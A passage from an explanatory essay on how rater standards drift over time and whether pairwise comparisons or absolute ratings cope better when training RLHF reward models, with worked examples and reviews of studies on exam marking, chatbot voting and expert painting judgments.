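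Range-frequency theory describes another uneven change. In the earlier example, the gap between the ratings of the old news summary and the best one doubled, but their order did not change. The formula cannot reverse a pair, because within any one set of summaries a better one has both a higher place in the range and a higher rank. If this is the only change in raters' standards as outputs improve, raters will give very different scores but make the same choices.

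The result requires f to act on the impressions after noise has been added. If the rater's perception of quality is compressed before then, the probability can change. For example, if a jaded rater perceives only half the real difference between A and B but the noise stays the same, the rater still favours A, the better output, but the chance of picking it falls from 76 to 64 percent.

The function must also be *strictly* increasing. A rater who comes to see everything below some level as equally worthless can only guess when comparing two outputs below it. By contrast, a rater who gives both outputs a 1 only because the scale goes no lower may still see a clear difference between them, and can express it in a comparison even though the ratings are tied.

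### The argument in four premises

The case for comparisons can now be stated more exactly:

1. The rater's standard moves.
2. It moves equally for both outputs.
3. Nothing else in the judgment changes.
4. The rater judges both outputs on the same occasion.

It follows that the ratings of both outputs change, while the probability of choosing either one stays the same.

Comparisons are preferable to ratings because raters' standards move, although this movement does not make comparisons stable. If standards were fixed, a rating would be as stable as a comparison and would give more information about each output.

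A shift in a rater's standards cancels in the subtraction when it moves both scores equally. Suppose a rater has turned against long summaries, and A loses a full point for its length while the shorter B loses only half a point. A's lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.5, and the chance of picking A drops to 64 percent. A poor output can lose more points than a good one without affecting the choice, provided that the same increasing function applies to both impressions. The shift can distort the comparison when it depends on something other than how good each output seemed, such as its length.

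The requirement that nothing else changes means that the noise and the qualities in the formula must both stay constant. The noise matters because a rater who becomes twice as erratic will also pick A only 64 percent of the time. Holding the qualities constant rules out a *criteria change*, where the rater starts to weigh accuracy, style or some other feature differently.

A rater who judges both outputs on the same occasion plausibly applies the same standard to both. If the rater scores B before the standard rises and A afterwards, both get a 2, and A, the better output, appears no better than B. Putting the outputs side by side prevents this error, but it does not guarantee equal treatment, because a rater can be unfair to long summaries even when a short one is on the same screen.

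The algebra is sound, so the conclusion holds if real raters satisfy these premises. The most doubtful premise is that nothing else changes, since a rater's criteria may shift with experience.

### How exam researchers used the argument

British exam researchers adopted comparisons for much the same reason. Several exam boards offer qualifications in the same subject, and a grade from one board is supposed to be worth as much as the same grade from another. To check this, researchers used to have examiners judge whether scripts were above, at or below their own board's standard as they remembered it. The results depended on whether the examiners had the same standard in mind. From the 1990s, researchers increasingly asked examiners which of two scripts was better.

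Bramley notes that most discussions of the method claim that judges' standards cancel out, but few explain why. His explanation uses three judges and two scripts. A judge whose standard lies below both scripts will probably rate both as above standard. A judge whose standard lies between them will rate only the better script as above standard, and a judge whose standard is higher than both will rate both as below. But all three should tend to prefer the same script when asked to compare the two.

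Comparisons also solved a problem with the middle category. Examiners differed in how close to the boundary a script had to be to count as "at" the standard. In the threshold model, they differed in how far apart the two thresholds were as well as in where they lay. An examiner with a wide enough middle category would find no differences between the boards. Forcing a choice between two scripts removes the category, but Bramley points out that researchers could also have removed it from the old method by forcing examiners to say "above" or "below". Allowing ties in comparisons would bring the problem back, because each judge would have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie. The same problem can arise in interfaces that let raters of language models call a tie or say that one answer is "much better".

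Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, proposed replacing marks with comparisons altogether. He likened the cancellation to sport, where the better team is likely to win whatever the standard of the competition. "In theory", he wrote, any well-behaved judge should make the same relative judgment.

In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) say that a judge's bias doesn't matter as long as judges can perceive differences in quality "based on a set of shared criteria". Bramley similarly allows judges to differ in severity but requires them to have the same idea of what makes a script better. A severe examiner and a lenient one can therefore serve on the same panel, but if one examiner values argument and another values factual detail, they may disagree about which essay is better.

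Whitehouse (2013), in *Testing the validity of judgements about geography essays*, looked for evidence of shared criteria in the short notes that 23 teachers and examiners wrote after making comparisons. They had not received the mark scheme for the exercise, but they largely used its language, or that of the official assessment objectives, to describe the knowledge in the essays. This is encouraging, although people can use the same words and still give the criteria different weights. The judging also took only 15 days. A rater on a ten-week project has to keep applying the same criteria while both the outputs and the rater's idea of a good one have longer to change.

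## Changes in judgment that comparisons do not cancel

Suppose the rater on the summarization project looks for accuracy and style. Summary A is accurate but clumsy, with 3 points for accuracy and 1 for style. Summary B reads well but gets facts wrong, with 1 point for accuracy and 2.5 for style. In week one the rater gives accuracy a weight of 0.3 and style a weight of 0.7:

A = 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6

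B = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 2.05

By week ten the rater has caught many errors in fluent summaries and swapped the weights. A is now worth 2.4 and B 1.45, so the rater's preference switches from B to A. With the same noise as in the earlier examples (σ = 1), A's chance of winning rises from 38 to 75 percent.

This is a criteria change, and comparisons do not cancel it. One summary gains and the other loses, whereas a rise in strictness would lower both by the same amount. The ratings also change order, but a team that watched only the average would miss this, because the average quality of the two summaries rises only from about 1.8 to 1.9.

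Changing the weights can reverse a comparison only if each output is better on a different criterion. In this example, the reversal happens when the weight on accuracy passes 0.43. If A were better on both accuracy and style, it would win under any positive weights. Changes in criteria therefore matter most for pairs like this one.

### Do raters' criteria really change?

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024), in which nine programmers graded a language model's outputs with a thumbs up or down. For most of them, the model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing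 how often this happened, they required only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

Loosening the rule looks like an ordinary drop in the standard, but it could still change a comparison. Under the strict rule, a list with one common noun loses to a list with none. Under the looser rule, both lists pass, and the rater chooses between them on other grounds.

One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A rater's grades can therefore look steadier than the rater's opinions are. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds and found a similar problem between raters, who sometimes gave the same scores for different reasons. Raters who agree on one pair for different reasons may disagree on the next.

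Shankar and colleagues' participants graded single outputs instead of comparing them. Their criteria changed while they were still working out what they wanted, which a rater with a settled rubric might not need to do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed similar revisions among experts and lay users, but suggests that people may be responding to the particular outputs in front of them without changing their criteria in any lasting way. Even a temporary response is a problem for a team with a steadily improving model, because the outputs in week ten differ from those in week one. But a rater who went back to early outputs might also return to the early criteria.

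Some evidence suggests that criteria can hold steady while scores move. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas came from a language model. The seventh, written by a human, reappeared unchanged the second time, without warning. Participants gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and separate scores for eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, so Zhang and colleagues could estimate how much each quality counted toward the overall score.

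Participants were only moderately consistent about the repeated idea. An individual's overall score had to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise. But the weights on the eight qualities did not change significantly between the two occasions.

This is encouraging for comparisons, but it does not show that individual raters keep the same criteria. The analysis estimated one set of weights for the whole group, so people who came to care more about originality could have offset others who came to care less. Participants also saw at most 13 different ideas and had a fixed list of qualities to score, while Shankar and colleagues' participants could revise their lists. A written rubric may well keep criteria steadier, but neither study tested that directly.

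When a rater's criteria change, the resulting error is hard to see in pooled data. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), which proposes a training method for preferences that change over time, points out that methods that assume fixed preferences treat such changes as label noise. If half the comparisons of A and B come from week one and half from week ten, A wins about 56 percent of them. A standard analysis would rank A slightly above B, which was not the rater's opinion in either week.

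### Changes in discernment

Practice may also improve a rater's *discernment*, meaning the ability to tell outputs apart. In Case V of Thurstone's model, better discernment means less noise (a smaller σ) in each impression. If practice lowers σ from 1 to 0.5, the chance of picking a summary that is 1 unit better rises from 76 percent to 92 percent.

An analyst who doesn't know that σ has changed will keep it at 1 and infer a quality gap of 2 from the 92 percent win rate. The fitted gap has doubled, but the two summaries are the same as before.

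The rater still favors the same summary, so this does no harm if the team only wants to know which is better, but it matters if the team wants to measure progress. Suppose the team releases three models in turn, each 1 unit better than the one before. Raters compare the first two in week one and the last two in week ten, after their discernment has improved. The fitted scale shows a gain of 1 unit followed by a gain of 2, as if progress had sped up.

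Ratings cope better with this change. When σ halves, each summary's scores become less scattered, but their averages stay almost the same.

Chen and colleagues provide some evidence on whether discernment changes in practice. They followed pairs of fixed model versions on the website Chatbot Arena. If visitors had become more discerning, those who picked a winner should have chosen the stronger model more often. In 2024 they chose it about two thirds of the time, with no upward or downward trend. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change over a little more than seven months ran from −1.9 to 1.9 percentage points. Visitors rejected both answers increasingly often during the same months.

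The results for 2023 are less clear. The stronger model's share of wins fell during the first months of the data, at one point to 9.4 percentage points below its level in May 2023. Visitors cast few votes then, on a small set of early models, so the decline is weak evidence. But less discerning visitors would produce the same pattern, and visitors with new criteria might too.

The flat share in 2024 is also inconclusive because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a pooled share can hide opposite changes in different pairs. Visitors could also reject both answers, and as more of them did so, the mix of comparisons that produced a winner may have changed.

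### Unequal shifts

A mild dislike of long summaries makes a rater less likely to pick a better but longer one, and a stronger dislike can make the rater usually pick the worse one. Suppose summary A has 300 words and a quality of 3, while summary B has 100 words and a quality of 2. At first the rater doesn't mind length and picks A 76 percent of the time. After weeks of long summaries, the rater starts subtracting 0.75 points for every hundred words beyond the first hundred. A drops to 1.5, B stays at 2, and the chance of picking A falls to 36 percent.

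If the rater also becomes stricter by one point about everything, A drops to 0.5 and B to 1. The chance of picking A is still 36 percent, because the comparison cancels the general strictness but not the dislike of length.

Ratings would put the two summaries in the same new order but make the cause easier to find. A's rating falls by 2.5 points and B's by 1, which suggests that something about A has begun to bother the rater, while the comparison shows only that B now tends to win.

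An unequal shift like this one is mathematically a change in criteria, because the weight on length has gone from zero to negative, but it can happen without anyone revising a rubric. A rater who is tired of long summaries may penalize them without noticing, and would sincerely report using the same criteria as in week one.

### Order and cycles

A choice can also depend on how the task presents the pair. Suppose a rater unconsciously adds half a unit to whichever summary comes first. If A is truly 1 unit better than B, the rater picks A 86 percent of the time when it comes first and 64 percent when it comes second. Showing each order equally often brings the average to 75 percent, close to the 76 percent expected without bias. But if the team always puts the newer model's output first, it will overestimate the improvement.

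People comparing two chatbot answers may have little bias of this kind. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website that shows people answers from two anonymous models side by side. The answer labeled A won 49.94 percent of the time.

Order may matter more when the outputs are long or numerous. Leech and Chambers watched ten examiners rank physical education exam scripts in packs of four. One examiner started with a different script in each pack after finding that otherwise "you end up with all the A's being number ones". This is one person's impression, but someone who reads four scripts in a row has more chance to forget or reinterpret the early ones than someone who reads two.

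Three of the ten examiners added up marks for each script, against instructions, and one of the three never referred to the other scripts while judging. That examiner was in effect rating each script separately and then sorting the ratings. An examiner's severity still cancels if it stays constant from the first script to the last, but the examiner has to keep it constant without directly comparing scripts.

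A different problem arises when choices run in a circle. Suppose three summaries have these scores:

| Summary | Accuracy | Style | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the rater picks whichever summary is better on more of the three qualities, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this cycle because it ranks summaries by a single score. It would give all three the same score, and so a 50% chance of winning each comparison.

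If a rater prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, the result depends on which summaries the team pairs. When the team compares A with B in week one and with C in week ten, A wins and then loses, although the rater hasn't changed. Separate ratings of the three summaries can't form a cycle like this, though they can tie.

In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists cyclic preferences in complex cases among the ways people violate the axioms used to justify a single reward number. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports cycles in AI judges' preferences in 10.8 percent of cases with a smaller Llama 3 model and 7.6 percent with a larger one. Some of these cycles may have come from close calls, since a judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three items.

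### Attention to surface differences

Placing two outputs side by side makes their differences stand out, including differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with four open language models as judges. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. The rewritten answer became the winner about 35 percent of the time when the judges compared the answers directly, and about 9 percent of the time when they scored each answer separately.

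In a second experiment, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93 percent of pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of pairs and usually chose a winner based on a difference unrelated to the formatting instructions.

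A further test counts against the possibility that the scores were stable only because they were too coarse to register anything. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that broke one or more of the formatting instructions and made them more assertive. The judges still scored the correct answer higher about as often as before, but they chose it much less often in direct comparisons, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions.

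It is unclear how far these results apply to people. Human votes do correlate with surface features. In the Compar:IA data, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11 percent higher odds of winning, after Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for the models' identities and the other features they measured. That would turn an even contest into about 53 to 47. The association was smaller in conversations that went beyond one exchange. Bold text may matter less once people have read more, but people chose whether to continue, which could also explain the difference.

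Such associations don't show that formatting caused the votes, and the data contain no separate ratings to compare with the votes. Surface features can also affect human ratings. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* rated dense answers with many references as better, even when the references were of doubtful quality. The results from Tripathi and colleagues are a good reason to test whether comparisons make this tendency worse in people, but their figures of 35 and 9 percent should not be taken as estimates for human raters.

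If raters always favor bold text to the same degree, their comparisons are less accurate but no less stable, so the same two answers get the same verdict in week one and week ten. This bias can still distort a team's view of progress if the model learns to use more bold text, because newer outputs will then win more often without being better.

The table sets each of these effects beside the shared shift, which comparisons do cancel.

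| Change or effect | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Shared shift | Both scores move in the same direction | No change |
| Criteria change | Some scores rise and others fall, and the average may hide it | The choice can reverse if each output has a different strength |
| Change in discernment | Scores become more or less scattered, with nearly the same averages | The same output is favored, but the fitted gap grows or shrinks |
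| Unequal shift | Scores fall most for the type of output that raters penalize | The shared part cancels, but the rest can reverse the choice |
| Order of presentation | Earlier outputs can affect the score | One position may have an advantage, which balancing the order largely removes |
| Cyclic choices | Cannot occur within one set of scores | The winner depends on which outputs meet |
| Surface differences | A small effect in AI judges, and some influence on people | A larger effect in AI judges, with the size in people uncertain |

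## Ratings and comparisons in training a reward model

Researchers brought comparisons into RLHF mainly because people found them easier to give consistently than absolute ratings, and because some tasks were easier to learn from them. Moving standards were not their main concern, but they collected judgments while their systems were improving, so raters' standards could have moved.

### Why RLHF adopted comparisons

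According to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers were using comparisons to train a system's behavior directly by 2011, and only later used them to train reward models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the idea to much harder tasks. They showed contractors two one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. Contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

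They used comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks. They report this as their experience and give no measurement of it. The scores might have differed between contractors, varied at random from clip to clip, or fallen as the robot improved, and only the last would mean that the raters' standards had moved.

Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons are easier for a reward model to learn from. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward and either picked the better clip or gave each clip's exact total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently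 better. The program's standard never moved, so shifting standards can't explain the advantage on the robot tasks.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used comparisons to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, following earlier work on summarization. Their labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They say they did this for speed. They used ratings only for evaluation, where labelers scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 7.

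For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowdworkers talk to a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Bai and colleagues note that the developers of LaMDA, a dialogue model from the same year, collected absolute ratings instead.

Christiano's and Bai's teams both kept collecting judgments as their systems improved, because a reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those it was trained on. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and added the new comparisons to the old ones. In a test with datasets of equal size, crowdworkers preferred the model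 trained on both old and new comparisons to one trained only on early data. Ouyang and colleagues describe the same cycle, though most of their comparisons were of outputs from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues mention changed expectations as a possible problem with comparisons. They converted win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and found that their early models' scores were closer together than in a previous experiment. Their main explanation is a change in how the models chose words, but they also suggest that the crowdworkers may have been different people, or may have come to expect more after working with better models. A shift that affected both responses equally could not have had this effect, because it would leave win rates unchanged. Higher expectations could have compressed the scores only by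 changing something else, for example by making the differences between weak models seem smaller.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Reward models are still usually trained on comparisons. Lambert describes this as common practice, with ratings often kept as additional information. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, describes a reward model trained on 82,000 pairs. One of the public sources for that data contains 40,000 pairs for which people marked their preference on a scale from −3 to 3.

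Some projects collect both formats for different purposes. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first scored each response on basic requirements such as safety and factual grounding, then compared responses for overall preference. Annotators for *PrivacyAlign* (2026) chose between two responses and answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it leaked sensitive information. Their standards have less room to shift on a question about a leak than on a score for overall quality, although annotators can still change their minds about what counts as sensitive.

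Other developers don't collect new judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an existing open reward model. A finished reward model's scoring cannot become stricter over time, but it retains any distortion in the judgments the model was trained on.

Human judgments and the rewards learned from them can take different formats. *Think Before You Score* (2026) trains a reward model for image generation with the help of comparisons but has it score each image separately. Scoring 16 images takes 16 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. A model that compares images directly may also change its choice when their order changes, which would give the image generator contradictory rewards.

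Recent work also suggests reasons to avoid ratings even when outputs are not improving. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tried to predict people's 1-to-5 scores from the text and from their mouse and eye movements, but explained only about 5 percent of the variation. Some workers may have given higher scores than others overall, and individuals rarely changed their score within a session. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that numerical scores can express much more than comparisons, but that using them well requires a model of how each annotator responds.

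Comparisons are not especially stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Across 75 comparisons, they chose the same response 68.0 percent of the time. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called one response much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. A shift in standards that affects both responses equally cannot explain the reversals, so they must come from noise or some other change in the participants' judgment. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences. Bai and colleagues had similarly discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences.

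### Pooling ratings from different weeks

Developers can train a reward model on ratings. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) closely followed Christiano and colleagues' setup, but asked people to label single clips with ratings such as "good" or "bad" instead of comparing pairs. Ratings cause difficulty when a training set combines ones made under different standards.

Suppose raters score two summaries in week one and two better ones in week ten, and their standard rises by 3 points in between. Using rating = *q* − *s* and ignoring noise, they give these scores:

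| Summary | Week | Quality | Standard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The best-fitting straight line through all four points is

rating = 2.7 − 0.2 × quality

The slope is negative, so better summaries appear worse. A reward model that learned this line would give A, the worst summary, a score of 2.3 and D, the best, a score of 1.7. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model toward worse summaries.

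A rise of 3 points is extreme, more than double the largest fall in the listening tests, but smaller rises also distort what the reward model learns. In this example, the slope equals 1 minus 0.4 times the rise in the standard, so it becomes negative only when the rise exceeds 2.5 points. If the standard rises by 2 points, as much as average quality does, the slope is 0.2, and the reward model learns only a fifth of the true value of an improvement.

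A real reward model has to infer a summary's quality from its text, so it can make a different error. Suppose both week-ten summaries end with a one-line conclusion and neither week-one summary does. The reward model could fit all four ratings perfectly by adding a point for each point of quality and subtracting 3 for the conclusion. It would order the summaries correctly within each week, but it would also teach the language model to avoid one-line conclusions, which are harmless.

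An analyst who knows the dates can make this correction deliberately by fitting a line with a separate starting level for each week. This gives the correct slope of 1, but it discards any information about how the two weeks compare.

Comparisons within each week need no such correction. Whatever their standard, raters tend to prefer B to A in week one and D to C in week ten. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better summary wins 73 percent of the time in both cases, which correctly implies a gap of one unit.

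### Linking early and late outputs

These comparisons still don't show whether the week-ten summaries are better than the week-one summaries. Suppose the reward model gives A and B rewards of 0 and 1. It could give C and D rewards of 2 and 3, which would match their true quality, or −10 and −9. Both versions have a one-unit gap within each week, so they fit the comparisons equally well. If raters never compare an early output with a late one, the labels alone cannot put the two batches on one scale.

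Reward-model data generally has this gap. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that Bradley-Terry scores are fixed only up to an additive constant, and that a set of outputs never compared with the rest has its own constant. This hardly matters on a chatbot leaderboard, where every model is compared with many others. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. But in a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one pair, so no comparison links one pair to another.

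Reward models still work because they can learn from features that many responses share. If summaries that cover the main facts win in both weeks, the reward model can learn to reward coverage and will raise the scores of the week-ten summaries for having more of it. This fails for a feature that differs between weeks but not within pairs. In the example, both week-ten summaries have a one-line conclusion and neither week-one summary does, so the comparisons contain no evidence about whether the conclusion is good or bad. The reward model may still assign it a value, but that value will depend on chance details of training.

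A *bridging pair* compares an early output with a late one, which supplies the missing evidence. Suppose raters compare B with C in week ten, and C wins 73 percent of the time. C is then one unit better than B, so the four summaries have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The higher standard in week ten cancels, as in any comparison. Because only one of the two summaries has a conclusion, the pair also gives the reward model some evidence about that feature.

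A single vote on a bridging pair shows which summary is better but not by how much, so a team needs many votes, though they can be spread over many pairs. Bridging pairs also cannot correct for a change in raters' criteria. If raters care more about accuracy in week ten, the bridging pairs measure the gap by the new criteria, while the week-one comparisons still reflect the old ones.

The two outputs in a bridging pair normally answer the same prompt, so the team has to run the new model on old prompts or the old model on new ones. Sun and colleagues argue that pairing responses to different prompts can produce better reward models.

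Bai and colleagues collected bridging pairs, though they didn't present them as a remedy for moving standards. They often deployed several model versions at once to monitor progress and possibly to make the data more diverse, and the two responses in their interface could come from different models. The links between versions come from pairs that contain both, so just adding each week's comparisons to the old dataset would not have created them.

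### What the training objective needs

Comparisons cannot tell a reward model whether two responses to a prompt deserve rewards of 2 and 3 or 102 and 103. For the usual training objective, this makes no difference. Developers want the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from the model they started with, so they maximize

average of *r*(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here *r*(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. The model in training, π, gives each response a probability π(y|x), and π_ref is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π_ref's, and β sets the size of the penalty for this change.

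Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use a known solution to this problem:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(*r*(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant *c* to the reward of every response to a prompt multiplies both the numerator for each response and Z(x) by exp(*c*/β), so the constant cancels.

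Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two summaries, their rewards are 3 and 2, and β is 1. After ideal training, the model writes the better one 73 percent of the time. With rewards of 103 and 102, the result is still 73 percent, because the extra 100 points raise the average reward by 100 no matter how often the model writes each summary.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a constant changes neither the Bradley-Terry preferences nor the optimal policy. Comparisons within a prompt therefore leave only this constant undetermined, and the objective doesn't use it. Developers can set it by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that responses written by their labelers averaged 0, while Christiano and colleagues gave their rewards a mean of 0 because the rewards' position was "underdetermined". *PrivacyAlign* avoids having to set the constant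 by rewarding a response according to its average margin over other responses to the same prompt.

The result holds only if the constant is the same for every response to the prompt. An error in the estimated gap between early and late outputs breaks this condition. Suppose the better summary in the example resembles the week-ten outputs, the worse one resembles the week-one outputs, and the true difference between them is one unit. If the reward model scores everything like the week-ten outputs 3 units too low, the worse summary scores 2 units higher than the better one. The trained model then writes the better summary only 12 percent of the time. Bridging pairs help prevent this error.

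The size of the fitted gap can change with the raters too. If they get better at telling two summaries apart and choose the better one 88 percent of the time instead of 73, the gap grows from 1 unit to 2, even though the summaries are the same. The invariance also doesn't determine how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

### Using ratings immediately

Ratings can also tolerate a moving standard if the learner uses them as soon as they arrive. This is the idea behind COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the learning rule that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed alongside their dog experiment. They interpret feedback as an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behavior:

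advantage = Q − V

Q is the expected total reward from taking the action and then continuing with the current behavior. V is the average of Q over the actions the learner might take, weighted by how likely it is to take each one.

Suppose a poor, a fair and a good action have Q values of 1, 2 and 3. When the learner almost always takes the poor action, V is about 1, so the fair action has an advantage of about +1. Once the learner almost always takes the good action, V is about 3, and the fair action has an advantage of about −1. A trainer who first rewards the fair action and later punishes it therefore gives accurate feedback both times. The good action's advantage also shrinks toward zero as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can gradually stop praising it.

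COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues show that the learner converges on a local optimum (behavior that no small change would improve) if the average feedback for each action equals Q minus a baseline. The baseline can be any value that is the same for every action available in a given situation.

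Probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The baseline, which is the same for every action, therefore has no effect on average. Suppose a model writes summary A, with a quality of 3, half the time and summary B, with a quality of 2, the other half. Its one adjustable setting is the logarithm of the odds of writing A. With a learning rate of 1, each A adds half its rating to the setting, and each B subtracts half its rating.

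| | Standard of 0 | Standard of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of A | 3 | 0 |
| Rating of B | 2 | −1 |
| Change in the setting after A | +1.5 | 0 |
| Change in the setting after B | −1 | +0.5 |
| Average change | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The model learns to favor A equally fast under both standards, but the individual changes vary less under the higher one, which makes learning less erratic. A standard that rises as the model improves can therefore help.

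Storing the ratings removes this tolerance. If the team keeps B's early rating of 2 and A's later rating of 0, B appears better. MacGlashan and colleagues criticize TAMER, an earlier method, for a related reason. TAMER uses feedback as examples of a reward, on the assumption that this reward does not depend on the learner's current behavior. When a trainer praises a robot less because it has already learned a task, TAMER can lower its estimate of the behavior's value, and the robot may unlearn the task. Training a reward model on pooled ratings relies on the same assumption.

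COACH requires a person to be present while the system learns. Christiano and colleagues considered this infeasible for Atari games, which can take thousands of hours of play to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks that learned Minecraft tasks from raw pixels, but the method still needs a human trainer during learning. RLHF avoids this requirement only by storing and reusing human judgments.

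COACH can also handle a moving standard only if that standard is the same for every action at the time of the update. If raters stretch their scale as outputs improve, the gap between A's and B's ratings grows, and the model takes larger steps in the same direction. If raters start to dislike long summaries, their ratings can push the model toward the worse summary, just as comparisons would.

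## Tests of both formats on the same items

Several research groups have had people judge the same items in both formats. Comparisons did clearly better in one study, ratings did slightly better in another, and a third found almost no difference. These studies mostly measured whether raters agreed with one another over a short period, so the raters' standards had little time to move.

### Experts judging paintings

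The strongest result for comparisons comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 works, with five specialists and 50 paintings in each of three categories. Each specialist first scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, color, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, each specialist compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same five criteria, choosing a winner or a tie on each.

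Zhao and colleagues then turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured how well the five rankings in a panel agreed. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. They also split each panel in two and correlated the halves' rankings. The correlation was 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for ratings.

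However, the experts put far more work into the comparisons, making 45,900 of them and giving 3,750 ratings. The average expert spent about half an hour rating and seven hours comparing. On any one quality, an expert scored each painting once but judged it in about 24 comparisons, so a careless judgment affected the ranking from comparisons much less. Had the experts scored each painting four times and averaged the results, the random noise would have halved, and W would probably have risen.

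Zhao and colleagues say that their control analyses rule out this explanation. In one analysis, they determined which painting each expert had rated higher in each of the 612 pairs and compared those verdicts with the ones from direct comparison. Both formats then have the same number of verdicts, but the ratings still involve fewer judgments, because each rating is reused in about 24 pairs. In another analysis, which used smaller panels, a single expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's, against 0.791 for a single expert's ratings. This controls for the number of experts, but each expert had still spent about 15 times as long comparing as rating.

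The first analysis is still useful because it measures agreement on individual pairs, where neither format benefits from averaging over many judgments. All five experts gave the same verdict on 42.4 percent of pairs when they compared directly and on 28.7 percent when the verdicts came from ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for ratings. The advantage of comparisons is therefore probably not due to effort alone.

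The coarse rating scale may explain part of the remaining difference. Even an expert who spread 50 paintings evenly over five scores would leave 18 percent of the pairs tied, and some experts used the scale much less evenly. One gave a 1 or a 5 in 81 percent of cases. The order of the tasks may also have helped the comparisons, since the experts had already studied every painting before they started comparing. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule this out.

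None of this tests whether a rater's standard cancels out in a comparison. The experts did differ in severity, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65. But Kendall's W is calculated only from how each expert ranked the items, so it would be just as high if every expert were equally strict. The comparisons must have produced more agreement for other reasons, such as finer distinctions or less noise.

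### Combining the two formats

Zhao and colleagues use comparisons to order the paintings and ratings to place them on the 1-to-5 scale. They first choose *anchors*, paintings whose ratings fix the scale. For each category and quality, they look for two paintings at each of the scores 2, 3 and 4, picking those on which the experts agreed most.

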